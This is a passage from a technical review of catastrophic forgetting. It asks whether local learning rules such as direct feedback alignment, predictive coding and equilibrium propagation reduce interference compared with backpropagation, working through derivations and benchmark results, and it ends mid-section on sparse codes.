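One reason to expect less forgetting from local rules is that networks trained by backpropagation forget catastrophically, while brains, which probably do not use it, usually forget gradually. Folchini (2024), in *Direct Feedback Alignment for Continual Learning*, suggests that the learning rule could account for the difference. Backpropagation computes one error for the whole network and changes every weight to reduce it, including weights that earlier tasks depend on. A rule that responds only to activity at each connection might preserve more of what the network learned earlier.

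### A local rule that forgets

A network with a single layer of weights has no hidden units, so gradient descent on it needs no backward pass. Each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, e\, x_i$$

Backpropagation updates its last layer this way. Used alone, this update is called the delta rule, and it is about as local as a supervised rule can be.

Suppose a network has two inputs, one output and weights that start at zero. It first learns to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and both weights rise together to 0.5. Then it learns to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Its output for this input starts at 0.5, and only the first weight has an active input, so that weight falls to 0 while the second stays at 0.5. The output for (1, 1) has now dropped from 1 to 0.5.

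Nothing here travelled between layers, and the rule left alone the one weight that had no part in the second lesson. The network forgot because both lessons used the first weight. In general, one update on an input $x_B$ changes the answer to another input $x_A$ by

$$\Delta \hat{y}(x_A) = -\eta\, e_B\,(x_A\cdot x_B)$$

The dot product $x_A\cdot x_B$ measures how much the two inputs overlap, and in the example it is 1. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 0, so neither lesson could disturb the other, however long the network trained.

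Lack of capacity doesn't cause the forgetting either, since the weights (0, 1) answer both lessons correctly. If the network repeats the first lesson and then the second, its answer to the first ends at 0.75, and after another round at 0.875. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* proves more generally that when one set of weights can solve every task and the tasks recur in random order, a linear model's forgetting after $k$ tasks is at most of order $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$, regardless of the number of inputs.

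Learning without labels does not prevent forgetting. If a neuron follows Oja's rule on inputs that vary along one direction, and then on inputs that vary along another, its weights turn to the new direction and lose the old one. The only exception is when the two directions are exactly at right angles, because the neuron then does not respond to the new inputs and learns nothing from them.

In a deeper network, the overlap between inputs gives way to a more general quantity. If training on $x_B$ changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta_B$, the output $f$ for the old input changes by approximately

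$$\Delta f(x_A) \approx \nabla_\theta f(x_A)\cdot\Delta\theta_B$$

The formula depends on the weight change but not on the method that produced it, so a rule can reduce interference by making smaller changes or by making them in directions that barely affect the old answers. A local rule doesn't necessarily do either. Ordinary training seems particularly bad at keeping changes to those directions. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) finds that updates for a new task tend to align with the directions in which the old task's loss curves most sharply, and compares them to an adversarial attack on the old knowledge.

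### Rules that follow the same gradient

Two local rules, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, recover the backpropagation gradient when the nudge is very small. If a network trained this way and one trained with backpropagation start with the same weights, see the same examples in the same order and take the same steps, they will end with the same weights and will have forgotten the same things.

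The argument extends to rules that are local in time as well as space. *Equilibrium Propagation with Continual Weight Updates* (2020) describes a version that changes the weights throughout the nudged phase ("continual" refers to these updates, not to learning tasks in sequence). With small enough learning rates, its updates provably follow the gradients of backpropagation through time, the form of backpropagation used for networks that run over many time steps. In the experiments, networks trained better the more closely they followed those gradients. This is a problem for anyone hoping these rules will forget less, because following the gradients more closely also brings their forgetting closer to backpropagation's.

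The argument does not cover Hebbian learning, the Forward-Forward algorithm, feedback alignment, or predictive coding with its outputs fixed to their targets. In a small predictive coding network, *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* measured a cosine between the local update and the gradient of 1.0000 for the smallest nudges, 0.76 for a nudge of 1, and about 0.62 with fixed outputs. Updates that differ this much from the gradient could cause a different amount of interference. Interference depends partly on target alignment, which is the cosine between the output error and the change in output that an update produces.

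### Local networks without protection

The same review, posted in July 2026, includes a benchmark of local networks on sequential tasks. Its main classifier has 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, and learns by predictive coding with fixed outputs and 15 settling steps per update. The main test is class-incremental Split-MNIST.

With no protection, the network scored 19.3% because it classified the last two digits almost perfectly and got every earlier one wrong. The review calls this chance level, although guessing among ten digits would give 10%. Accuracy on the first pair fell from 99.9% to zero after one new task.

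These networks had fixed outputs, which put them outside the regime where the equivalence with backpropagation holds, so the review is not quite right to attribute the collapse to that equivalence. The result shows that a local rule can differ somewhat from the gradient and still forget completely. However, the class-incremental test is too severe to reveal a modest advantage. An unprotected backpropagation network also ends near 20%, and a rule that forgot a little less would probably end there too.

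A comparison on two successive tasks is more sensitive. After 400 rounds of training, the local network seemed to have a large advantage over a matching backpropagation network, losing only 6.5% on the old task, but it had not finished learning the new one. When both networks were trained to convergence, each lost about 38% on the old task.

### What replay adds

The benchmark's local networks did much better with replay. After each task, the replay method trains a small generator for each new class, using either Oja's rule or a predictive coding network. During later tasks, the generators produce imitation images of the old classes, a frozen copy of the previous classifier labels them, and the network trains on them along with the new data. Every step uses local updates. The table gives final class-incremental accuracies in per cent.

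| Dataset | No protection | Self-generated replay | Joint-training ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 19.3 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Split-Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing) | 20.0 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | 16.0 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replay recovers 96%, 98% and 93% of the three ceilings. The review's conclusion gives 96–98% for CIFAR-10 too, which does not match its own figures. The ceilings are low. The MNIST ceiling is well below what backpropagation reached in the comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 ceiling is 39.6% because the network is shallow and works on raw pixels.

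The imitations have to resemble real images. Replaying random noise labeled by the old classifier reached only 23.2% accuracy on Split-MNIST, because those labels carry little information about digits. A generator that captured one direction of variation per digit reached 76.1%, one with 16 directions reached 86.5%, and one with 64 reached 88.1%. Replaying real stored images gave 90.2%. The method stores no past images, but storing 16 directions per digit takes as much memory as storing 16 images per digit, because each direction is as large as an image.

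The review says that its local method "surpasses" backpropagation in continual learning, scoring 86.8% against 19.4% for a backpropagation network protected by synaptic intelligence, a weight penalty related to EWC. But the local method used replay, and the benchmark has no backpropagation network with the same replay, so the comparison is not evidence that the local rule contributed anything. The result does show that replay can work without backpropagation. Weight penalties transferred less well. In the review's test of EWC on the local network, the penalty made the settling process unstable.

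The benchmark also uses generators separate from the classifier, although the review presents one network's ability to do both jobs as a natural advantage of energy-based learning. Cook, Sassatelli and colleagues (2026) tried to use a single network in *Generative Replay for Equilibrium Propagation*. They trained Hopfield networks by equilibrium propagation, then released all the units, including the inputs, so that the network would settle into an imitation of something it had learned. Standard training gave degenerate patterns because the inputs stay fixed throughout, so the network learns which outputs go with an input but not what a plausible input looks like.

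Cook and colleagues also had to leave some input units free during training so that the network learned to reconstruct them. With this change, replay from a frozen copy of the network reached 75% on class-incremental Split-MNIST and 64% on Split-CIFAR-10. The 64% is not comparable with the 37.0% above, because here the Hopfield network received features from a large pretrained network instead of pixels. Schwartz (2026), in *General Continual Learning*, also generates replay samples from the classifier itself, using a method that steers the network's activity with feedback, and reports less forgetting on Split-MNIST. In each of these cases the protection comes from replay, as it does for backpropagation.

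Besides forgetting old tasks, a network trained with a local rule can lose the ability to learn new ones. *Why do continual physical learners need sleep?* (2026) studies 50 elastic networks of 128 nodes and 355 bonds, in which each bond adjusts its stiffness using only its own tension in two states. In each task, a pull at one point must produce a tension of opposite sign and 0.4 times the strength at another point. Fewer networks could learn a task after training on a stream of others than when that task came first.

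### Changing the rule and keeping the protection

*Does Alignment help continual learning?* (Daram and Kudithipudi, 2024) makes the comparison missing from the benchmark. It keeps the networks, tasks and protection methods the same and replaces backpropagation with three rules that have separate feedback weights. All three rules still send the output error back layer by layer, but they learn the feedback weights instead of copying the forward ones.

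Only one of the three, information alignment, trains its feedback weights with local quantities alone. It strengthens a feedback connection when the units at both ends are active together, and limits both the weights and the signals they carry. Symmetric alignment pulls the feedback weights towards the forward weights, which it therefore has to read. Activation alignment tries to make the two sets of weights produce matching activity. These are final accuracies on Split-MNIST, in per cent, with no protection against forgetting:

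| Rule | Domain-incremental | Task-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 61.2 | 84.3 |
| Information alignment (local) | 60.6 | 83.8 |
| Symmetric alignment | 62.7 | 84.2 |
| Activation alignment | 63.3 | 85.5 |

The differences are small, and the local rule scores lowest in both columns. Daram and Kudithipudi also combined each rule with up to six methods that protect weights or neurons and, on harder photographs, with four replay methods. Many of the gaps between information alignment and backpropagation are within the variation between runs, but information alignment had the lower average in 50 of the 51 comparisons they report. With replay of stored examples on class-incremental CIFAR-10, for example, information alignment reached 41.3% and backpropagation 44.8%.

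Final accuracy does not measure forgetting alone, so these results do not prove that the local rule forgets more. Daram and Kudithipudi attribute the local rule's larger losses on difficult tasks to feedback that approximates the true gradient less well. They still conclude that alignment rules can help continual learning, but the gains come mostly from the two non-local rules and never exceed about 2.5 percentage points. With those two rules, the network's internal activity also changed less after a new task, though this brought little extra accuracy.

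### Direct feedback alignment, the best contrary case

The strongest evidence that changing the rule can reduce forgetting comes from DFA. Its fixed feedback tends to select one solution among many, which Refinetti and colleagues named *degeneracy breaking*. *Exploring the Potential of Direct Feedback Alignment for Continual Learning* (Folchini, Arora and Goldt, 2025) builds on this tendency. If the feedback stays the same from task to task, it might keep pulling the weights back to the same region, much as EWC keeps them near their old values.

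There is also an argument for changing the feedback matrix with each task. The hidden weights would then move in a different direction each time, and orthogonal updates interfere less. The experiments detailed in Folchini's thesis support both ideas. Networks with the same feedback grew more alike over successive tasks even when they started from different weights, and updates became almost orthogonal after the feedback changed.

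The main experiments used three-layer networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. In the split version of Fashion-MNIST, each task contains two kinds of clothing. In the permuted version, each task contains all ten kinds, with the pixels shuffled into a new fixed order. The table shows forgetting as the percentage of accuracy lost between learning each task and the end of the sequence. Every method was tuned to learn individual tasks as well as possible.

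| Method | Domain, split | Domain, permuted | Task, split | Task, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 37.8 | 57.6 | 15.0 | 49.5 |
| DFA, same feedback throughout | 35.5 | 45.8 | 29.4 | 50.1 |
| DFA, new feedback for each task | 45.8 | 71.8 | 9.8 | 44.5 |
| Backpropagation, slower hidden layers | 40.5 | 49.4 | 9.7 | 47.0 |
| EWC | 46.9 | 55.7 | 4.5 | 46.5 |

DFA beats ordinary backpropagation in all four columns, but only if the experimenter picks the right version for each scenario. Constant feedback helps in the domain-incremental scenario, where all tasks share one output layer and similar internal representations are useful. In the task-incremental scenario, each task has its own output layer, and new representations close to the old ones overwrite them. On the split tasks, constant feedback nearly doubles the forgetting. Changing the feedback when a new task begins helps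 there but hurts in the domain-incremental scenario. It also requires a signal that the task has changed, which an unlabelled stream does not provide.

DFA's largest advantage is 12 points, on the permuted domain-incremental test. It learned each task slightly less well there, averaging 88.2% just after training against 89.7% for backpropagation, though longer training closed the gap. Its advantage on the split domain-incremental test is much less impressive than it looks, because both methods ended close to chance on the four old tasks. By the thesis's definition of forgetting, the figures imply accuracies of about 56% for DFA and 53% for backpropagation, where guessing gives 50%. On the original MNIST digits, DFA with constant feedback forgot about as much as backpropagation in the domain-incremental scenario.

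### How much of the effect is slower learning?

DFA's feedback matrix multiplies every update to the hidden layers, so small feedback weights mean small updates. Folchini found that shrinking these weights reduced both forgetting and how much the network learned. If the feedback is zero, the hidden layers never change and only the output layer learns. In the task-incremental scenario, such a network forgets nothing because each task has its own output weights. However, it reached only 80.9% accuracy on the permuted tasks.

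Folchini therefore ran backpropagation with a lower learning rate in the hidden layers, shown in the table as "slower hidden layers". On the permuted domain-incremental test, this removed about 8 of the 12 points that separated backpropagation from DFA. On the split task-incremental test, the slowed backpropagation matched the better version of DFA almost exactly, and on the permuted task-incremental test the remaining difference was within the variation between runs. Slowing the hidden layers failed to help only on the split domain-incremental test.

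Tuning the methods for low forgetting instead of high accuracy weakens the case further. On the permuted domain-incremental test, backpropagation then forgot 23.1% and DFA with constant feedback forgot 26.2%, and their accuracy just after learning was nearly equal. In the task-incremental scenario, both versions of DFA reached zero forgetting while learning more than a network with frozen hidden layers, but backpropagation did too when its hidden layers learned slowly.

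This fits a broader pattern in networks trained by backpropagation. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varied how much networks change their internal features during training. Forgetting is low in the "lazy" regime, where features barely change. As feature learning increases, networks enter a regime with much more forgetting, at a point that depends on how similar the tasks are. Final performance is best at an intermediate level of feature learning. DFA with weak feedback looks like another way to reach that level, but adjusting a learning rate is simpler.

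Degeneracy breaking may still have some effect on forgetting. On the permuted task-incremental test, DFA with constant feedback forgot recent tasks faster than backpropagation but retained the earliest ones better. The drop in accuracy levelled off at no more than 59%, compared with 67% for backpropagation with slow hidden layers. Folchini thinks the alignment between forward and feedback weights may be responsible, which is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The backpropagation networks also used dropout, which randomly silences units during training, so the learning rule was not the only difference.

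Even if alignment protects old tasks, locality is probably not the reason. DFA is one of the less local rules in this family, and the proposed benefit comes from its fixed feedback. The protection also seems to disappear in class-incremental learning, where it is most needed. In preliminary tests, Folchini found that DFA's accuracy on a task fell to chance as soon as the network learned the next one. Restricting the loss to some of the classes preserved a trace of the first two tasks.

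## Can predictive coding disturb old knowledge less?

Predictive coding reproduces backpropagation's gradient only when the nudge to the outputs is tiny. With the outputs fixed at their targets, the hidden activity changes substantially before any weight does, and earlier researchers mostly tried to suppress this change. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that it is the method's main advantage. In what they call *prospective configuration*, the neurons first settle into the activity they should show after learning, and the weights then change to consolidate that activity. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the activity changes as a result.

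### Settling before learning

Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation sends the hearing error back through the network and weakens the connections along that path. Some of those connections are also used to predict smell, so on its next visit the bear will expect the smell of salmon less, although that prediction was right. Under prospective configuration, the hidden neurons become less active before any weight changes. The smell neurons then receive too little input, which creates a new error, and the same weight update strengthens their connections to compensate.

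The toy network used to explain predictive coding, with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, has the same structure. Song and colleagues trained a version of it for 24 updates. Under backpropagation, the output that was already correct moved away from its target and later came back. With predictive coding, it moved away much less. The difference could matter to an animal that has to act before it has finished learning.

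### Tests on small networks

Most of the experiments used Fashion-MNIST and a four-layer network with 32 units in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues kept the network small because large ones do well on this dataset whatever the learning rule. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rule, and predictive coding did better in every test.

| Test | Design | Advantage of predictive coding |
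|---|---|---|
| One example per update | 64 passes through the training images | Faster learning and lower best error |
| Limited data | Fewer training images per class | Lower best error |
| Two alternating tasks | Five kinds of clothing per task, the same five outputs, a switch every 4 updates, 84 updates in all | Less forgetting and faster relearning |
| Changing labels | 3,000 passes, with the meanings of five of the ten outputs shuffled every 64 passes | Much lower average error |
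| Deep network | 15 layers, 60 training images per class | Faster fall in error, with a gap that widened with depth |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, 80 passes | Lower best error |
| Reinforcement learning | Three simple control problems | More reward during training |

In the single-example test, small batches hurt backpropagation more than predictive coding because backpropagation relies on averaging to smooth out erratic updates. The test is online only in that the network updates after every example, since it sees each image 64 times.

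The alternating-task experiment is the most relevant to forgetting, but it is very short. At the default batch size of 32, the network trains on 128 images before the task changes, and it returns to each task about ten times. It therefore never learns one task thoroughly and then spends a long time on another, which is when catastrophic forgetting is worst. The summary measure is the average error on both tasks throughout training, so a rule can also score better simply by learning faster.

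The large advantage with changing labels is easier to interpret. Images of all ten kinds keep arriving, so the network continues to train on the labels that have not changed. As in the bear example, but on a larger scale, it must correct some outputs without disturbing the others.

These comparisons count examples and updates rather than computation, and in most tasks each predictive coding update needed about 60 settling steps. The backpropagation networks also minimised squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy.

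Song and colleagues also fitted small networks to data from people. In one experiment, 24 participants moved a stick while a force pushed it one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. When the "blue" force later appeared with a red background, participants responded differently to blue on the next trial. Predictive coding reproduces this because the feedback activates the hidden unit for the blue context, so that unit's connections can change. Backpropagation leaves the unit inactive, which prevents its outgoing weights from changing.

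In a brain-imaging study of 16 people, losing money on one option raised the expected value of the other when the two had opposite odds. Predictive coding again fitted the data and backpropagation did not. Both results suggest that people infer a hidden cause before they learn, but neither measures how long they keep older knowledge.

### Why backpropagation misses the direct path

For an output error $r = y - \hat{y}$ and an output change $\Delta\hat{y}$, target alignment is

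$$\frac{r\cdot\Delta\hat{y}}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\hat{y}\rVert}$$

An alignment of 1 means the output moves straight towards the target, and 0 means it moves at right angles to the error. Song and colleagues measured alignment in random linear networks with up to 25 layers of weights. It fell with depth under backpropagation but stayed much higher under predictive coding. They attributed this to predictive coding's similarity to another method, target propagation. Oliviers and colleagues considered that explanation incomplete and derived the effect directly for deep linear networks.

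Let $\hat{h}_l$ be the activity of layer $l$ on the forward pass, and let $M_l$ be the product of all the weight matrices after that layer, with $M_L = I$ for the output. If one weight matrix changes by a small $\Delta W_l$, the output changes by $M_l\,\Delta W_l\,\hat{h}_{l-1}$. For small steps, the contributions of the layers add up. Backpropagation makes the change $\Delta W_l = \eta\,M_l^{\top} r\,\hat{h}_{l-1}^{\top}$, so

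$$\Delta\hat{y}_{\text{BP}} = \eta\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert\hat{h}_{l-1}\rVert^2\,M_lM_l^{\top}\,r$$

The matrices $M_lM_l^{\top}$ can change the direction of the error, unlike the squared lengths, which are scalars and only rescale it. The matrices amplify the combinations of outputs that the hidden layers influence strongly and shrink the rest. As a result, the steepest path through the space of weights, which backpropagation takes, is generally not the direct path through the space of outputs.

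In predictive coding, settling stops when the forces on each hidden layer balance. In a linear network this means $\varepsilon_l = W_{l+1}^{\top}\varepsilon_{l+1}$, and repeating the step gives $\varepsilon_l = M_l^{\top}\varepsilon_L$. The errors must also account for the whole gap between prediction and target once the later weights have carried them forward to the output:

$$r = \sum_{l=1}^{L}M_l\,\varepsilon_l = \left(\sum_{l=1}^{L}M_lM_l^{\top}\right)\varepsilon_L = S\,\varepsilon_L$$

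The error left at the output is therefore $S^{-1}r$, where $S$ is the same matrix that appeared in the formula for the settled energy. Each weight change uses this corrected error and the settled activity $h^{*}_{l-1}$, which gives

$$\Delta\hat{y}_{\text{PC}} = \eta\sum_{l=1}^{L}(h^{*}_{l-1}\cdot\hat{h}_{l-1})\,M_lM_l^{\top}\,S^{-1}r$$

If the dot products in brackets have the same value $c$ in every layer, they factor out of the sum, leaving $\eta c\,SS^{-1}r = \eta c\,r$. The distortion then cancels, and the output moves exactly along the error. In real networks the dot products differ between layers, so the cancellation is only partial.

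### The toy network again

In the toy network, where every weight is 1 and the output error is (−2, 0), the matrices are

$$M_1M_1^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{-1}r = \begin{pmatrix}-4/3\\2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden unit settles from 1 to 1/3, so the dot product is 1 for the input weight and 1/3 for the output weights. The table splits the output change by the weights that cause it, leaving out the learning rate.

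| Method | From the input weight | From the output weights | Total | Target alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | (−2, −2) | (−2, 0) | (−4, −2) | 0.894 |
| Predictive coding | (−0.67, −0.67) | (−0.44, 0.22) | (−1.11, −0.44) | 0.928 |
| Predictive coding, layer-specific rates | (−0.67, −0.67) | (−1.33, 0.67) | (−2, 0) | 1 |

Predictive coding narrows the angle between the output change and the error from about 27° to 22°. It raises the correct output through that output's own weight, but not enough to offset the decrease caused by the shared input weight. Dividing each layer's learning rate by its dot product triples the rate for the output weights, so the two effects on the correct output cancel.

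Oliviers and colleagues proved that this correction gives perfect alignment on a single example in any deep linear network. It works even if settling stops early, because the errors carried forward always add up to $r$. Backpropagation can use a similar correction, dividing each layer's rate by $\lVert\hat{h}_{l-1}\rVert^2$. In the toy network both of these squared norms are 1, so dividing by them doesn't change backpropagation's update.

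Perfect alignment does not guarantee useful learning. Without any settling, the whole error stays at the output, so only the last layer of weights changes and the hidden layers learn nothing. The output still moves straight towards the target, which is why ending settling early raised alignment in the toy network.

### Depth, starting weights and the loss

The size of the advantage depends on the network's random starting weights. Oliviers and colleagues compared two ways of choosing them in linear networks with 512 units per layer. One keeps the overall level of activity about constant from layer to layer. The other, a version of Kaiming initialisation, is the default in the PyTorch software library, and in these networks it cuts the squared activity to a third at every layer. The table gives the average alignment after one update on one example.

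| Hidden layers | Backpropagation, steady activity | Predictive coding, steady activity | Backpropagation, PyTorch default | Predictive coding, PyTorch default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.999 | 0.672 | 0.806 |
| 8 | 0.711 | 0.990 | 0.528 | 0.573 |
| 12 | 0.675 | 0.980 | 0.463 | 0.161 |

With steady activity, predictive coding stays close to the direct path while backpropagation drifts. With the default weights, the advantage almost disappears at eight hidden layers and reverses at twelve, where predictive coding also becomes erratic, with a standard deviation of 0.517. Activity in the later layers is so weak there that settling can reverse its direction, which makes a dot product negative, and that layer then pushes the output the wrong way. When Oliviers and colleagues kept $S^{-1}$ but used the forward activity in the weight update, alignment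 at twelve layers was 0.506, so the matrix was still helping and the settled activity was causing the problem.

Backpropagation's alignment also falls when layers are narrow or when weights favour a few directions. Training can produce such weights, so predictive coding might help most when a trained network has to learn something new. Skip connections, which let activity bypass layers in many modern networks, slightly improve backpropagation's alignment, but predictive coding's remains higher.

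The exact cancellation also requires a squared error. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss changes as the outputs settle, so the network no longer applies $S^{-1}$ as its correction. In a linear digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, alignment was 0.980 for backpropagation and 0.952 for ordinary predictive coding. Calculating the output error once on the forward pass and holding it fixed raised predictive coding's alignment to 1.000. In a narrower network with three hidden layers of 64 units, the same change raised it to only about 0.90, compared with 0.915 for backpropagation.

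### Whole training runs

One well-aimed update may not speed up training overall, so Oliviers and colleagues trained linear networks with 20 units per layer to reproduce a fixed linear function, using batches of 64 examples and tuning the learning rate for each method. Predictive coding reached a low error in fewer updates with one hidden layer. With eight hidden layers, it clearly beat the alternatives when the starting weights kept activity steady.

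With one example per update, predictive coding still beat backpropagation. The layer-specific rates, which guarantee perfect alignment on each example, made little further difference, especially early in training. A small nonlinear network that learned to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits gave the same result. An update that is ideal for the current example may therefore be little better for the others.

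Examples in a batch also interfere with each other, and plain predictive coding has no mechanism to prevent this. Oliviers and colleagues correct it by multiplying each layer's update by the inverse of a matrix of correlations between forward and settled activity. If the batch is no larger than the narrowest layer, every example can then move straight towards its own target. This made training with batches of 64 much faster. But the correction is not a local rule, because each weight change depends on correlations across a whole layer and a whole batch. Oliviers and colleagues describe the rescaled versions as performance baselines and consider their calculations biologically implausible.

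They also tested plain predictive coding on nonlinear networks that reconstruct colour photographs. It had a lower error than backpropagation in all 18 combinations of dataset, depth and width. On CIFAR-10, with a bottleneck of 64 units, the error after 300 updates was 0.052 for predictive coding and 0.094 for backpropagation in the shallower network, and 0.067 and 0.166 in the deeper one. These results extend the evidence beyond linear networks, but they cover only early training, and each predictive coding update took 100 settling steps. On another dataset, the error of the deep backpropagation networks stayed near 0.234 at every bottleneck width, which suggests that they had barely begun to learn.

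### The link to natural gradients

Moving the output straight towards its target is an old goal in machine learning. The natural gradient, introduced by the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari in 1998, pursues it by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,F^{-1}\nabla L$$

EWC uses only the diagonal of this matrix, which gives one importance value per weight. The full matrix also describes how weights interact. A small weight change $v$ alters the network's predictions by approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}v^{\top}Fv$. The natural gradient uses this measure to find the step that reduces the loss most for a given change in predictions, whereas ordinary gradient descent does so for a given change in the weights.

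*Predictive coding, precision and natural gradients* (2021) noted that researchers had yet to explore the connection between natural gradients and predictive coding in detail. Oliviers and colleagues have since shown that, in deep linear networks, predictive coding with the batch correction reproduces the natural gradient exactly. The cosine between its update and the natural gradient update was 1.00000 in networks of three different depths. The cosine between the backpropagation update and the natural gradient update was about 0.08.

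*Understanding Predictive Coding as an Adaptive Trust-Region Method* (2023) offers a related theory of predictive coding's speed that does not rely on target alignment. In this theory, settling uses information about the curvature of the loss to choose a better direction and a safe step size. This should help the network escape saddle points, flat regions where gradient descent slows down, and experiments on small networks supported the prediction. The paper leaves reduced interference between weights for future work. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) develops the theory and uses the Fisher information to define the region of safe steps.

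Backpropagation can use the same kind of information. KFAC, a method published by James Martens and Roger Grosse in 2015, approximates each layer's part of the Fisher matrix with two small matrices, one for correlations between the layer's inputs and one for correlations between its error signals. The rescaled backpropagation that Oliviers and colleagues tested corrects only for the input correlations. Their experiments therefore show that predictive coding has an advantage over plain and partly corrected backpropagation, but not how it compares with a full natural-gradient method.

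### From one example to the next

In their discussion, Song and colleagues distinguish interference within a single association from interference between associations. Prospective configuration reduces the first kind, in which weight changes conflict while the network learns one association. Other mechanisms protect associations from each other, and Song and colleagues think the brain probably uses both these mechanisms and prospective configuration.

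The formula for the output change shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a network learns a new example $B$ with error $r_B$. Its answer to an old example $A$ then changes by

$$\Delta\hat{y}(x_A) = \eta\sum_{l=1}^{L}(h^{*}_{l-1,B}\cdot\hat{h}_{l-1,A})\,M_lM_l^{\top}\,S^{-1}r_B$$

The matrix $S^{-1}$ still corrects the direction, but towards the error on $B$. How far the old answer moves depends on the overlap between the two examples' activity, which $S^{-1}$ does not remove. If the overlap is the same in every layer, the old answer moves straight along the error on $B$, and if the old answer was already correct, all of that movement makes it worse.

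The two-input network that forgot under the delta rule has no hidden layer, so predictive coding has no hidden activity to settle and makes exactly the same updates. Every update has a target alignment of 1, the maximum, but learning the second answer still damages the first.

Experiments with natural gradients in backpropagation networks suggest the same. Khawand and Colliaux (2026), in *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning*, trained an 18-layer image classifier on streams of new classes, in a single pass with batches of ten images. They tested ordinary gradient descent and KFAC, each with several forms of replay, with and without corrections for the network's bias towards recent classes. They measured forgetting as the average drop from each task's best accuracy.

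| Setting | Accuracy, ordinary gradient | Accuracy, KFAC | Forgetting, ordinary gradient | Forgetting, KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all methods | 19.6% | 22.2% | 18.1% | 24.6% |
| Replay without further corrections | 15.9% | 16.9% | 33.1% | 43.8% |

In Khawand and Colliaux's averages, KFAC raised final accuracy but also increased forgetting, even though they present it as a way to reduce forgetting. They explain the accuracy gain more convincingly, arguing that the network learns each task faster and so ends with higher accuracy despite losing more when the task changes. They also used heavy damping, which keeps the update closer to the ordinary gradient, so they tested a fairly mild form of natural gradient.

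The result makes sense because an ordinary natural gradient computes its Fisher matrix from the current data. This matrix limits changes to the network's predictions on those inputs and contains no information about earlier tasks. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, tested a natural gradient of this kind on five sequences of image tasks, and it did poorly on most of them. Their version used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which ignores interactions between weights, so it is an imperfect stand-in for the method that predictive coding approximates.

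Garg and colleagues improved retention by adding information from the old tasks. They stored 80 gradients per task and a running estimate of the old Fisher information, then removed the part of each new update that would interfere with earlier answers. This worked well on most task sequences but poorly when each task shuffled the pixels. In *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a "co-natural" gradient, which uses the Fisher matrix of earlier tasks, also greatly reduced forgetting in networks trained by backpropagation, with or without replay.

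### Predictive coding on successive tasks

In *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) described better continual learning as a demonstrated advantage of predictive coding. Later evidence is less favourable. The benchmark in *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* used fixed outputs, the condition in which prospective configuration should help. Its predictive coding network still forgot as much as a matching backpropagation network once both had trained to convergence.

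That result is compatible with the alternating-task experiment. Predictive coding may damage old knowledge less during the first few updates on a new task, or need fewer updates to reach a given accuracy. With enough further training, overlapping activity can still erase the old answers. Oliviers and colleagues do not test successive tasks, so their theory does not show how much of the early advantage remains after further training.

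*Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (Nalagatla and Grandhe, 2025) reports a more favourable result. It compares two systems that generate imitations of old images for replay, one trained by predictive coding and the other by backpropagation. On Split-MNIST, forgetting was 2.1% with predictive coding and 5.8% with backpropagation. On Split-CIFAR-10, it was 8.3% and 18.7%. But the generators were different kinds of model, so the better one may have produced more useful images for reasons unrelated to the learning rule. The paper's headline figure, an average reduction in forgetting of 15.3%, also does not match these results, which show reductions of more than half.

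*Local learning is all you need* (2026), a study of predictive coding models and the brain, lists resistance to forgetting among the possible advantages that still need systematic investigation. In *Lifelong Neural Predictive Coding*, Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2019) reported that a predictive coding system forgot less than standard networks across several datasets. However, the system also used competition between neurons and sparse activity, and they attribute much of the reduction in forgetting to sparsity.

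## Which brain-inspired mechanisms protect old memories?

Changing the learning rule does not remove the main cause of forgetting, which is that tasks learned with the same neurons and weights interfere with each other. Brains appear to protect old memories by keeping most neurons silent at any moment, confining learning to parts of a neuron, making some synapses harder to change, and replaying old experiences during rest. Researchers have added versions of all four mechanisms to artificial networks. Most of these networks were trained by backpropagation, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a mechanism from that of a local learning rule.

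### Sparse, competitive codes

In a sparse code, only a few neurons are active for any input. Suppose each input switches on a random fraction $s$ of $n$ neurons, all equally strongly. Two unrelated inputs then share about $s^2n$ active neurons, out of $sn$ for each. If the delta rule trains the output weights, correcting the answer to input $B$ by one unit changes the answer to input $A$ by

$$\frac{x_A\cdot x_B}{\lVert x_B\rVert^2}\approx\frac{s^2n}{sn}=s$$

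With half the neurons active, the unwanted change is 0.5. With 5% active, it is 0.05.

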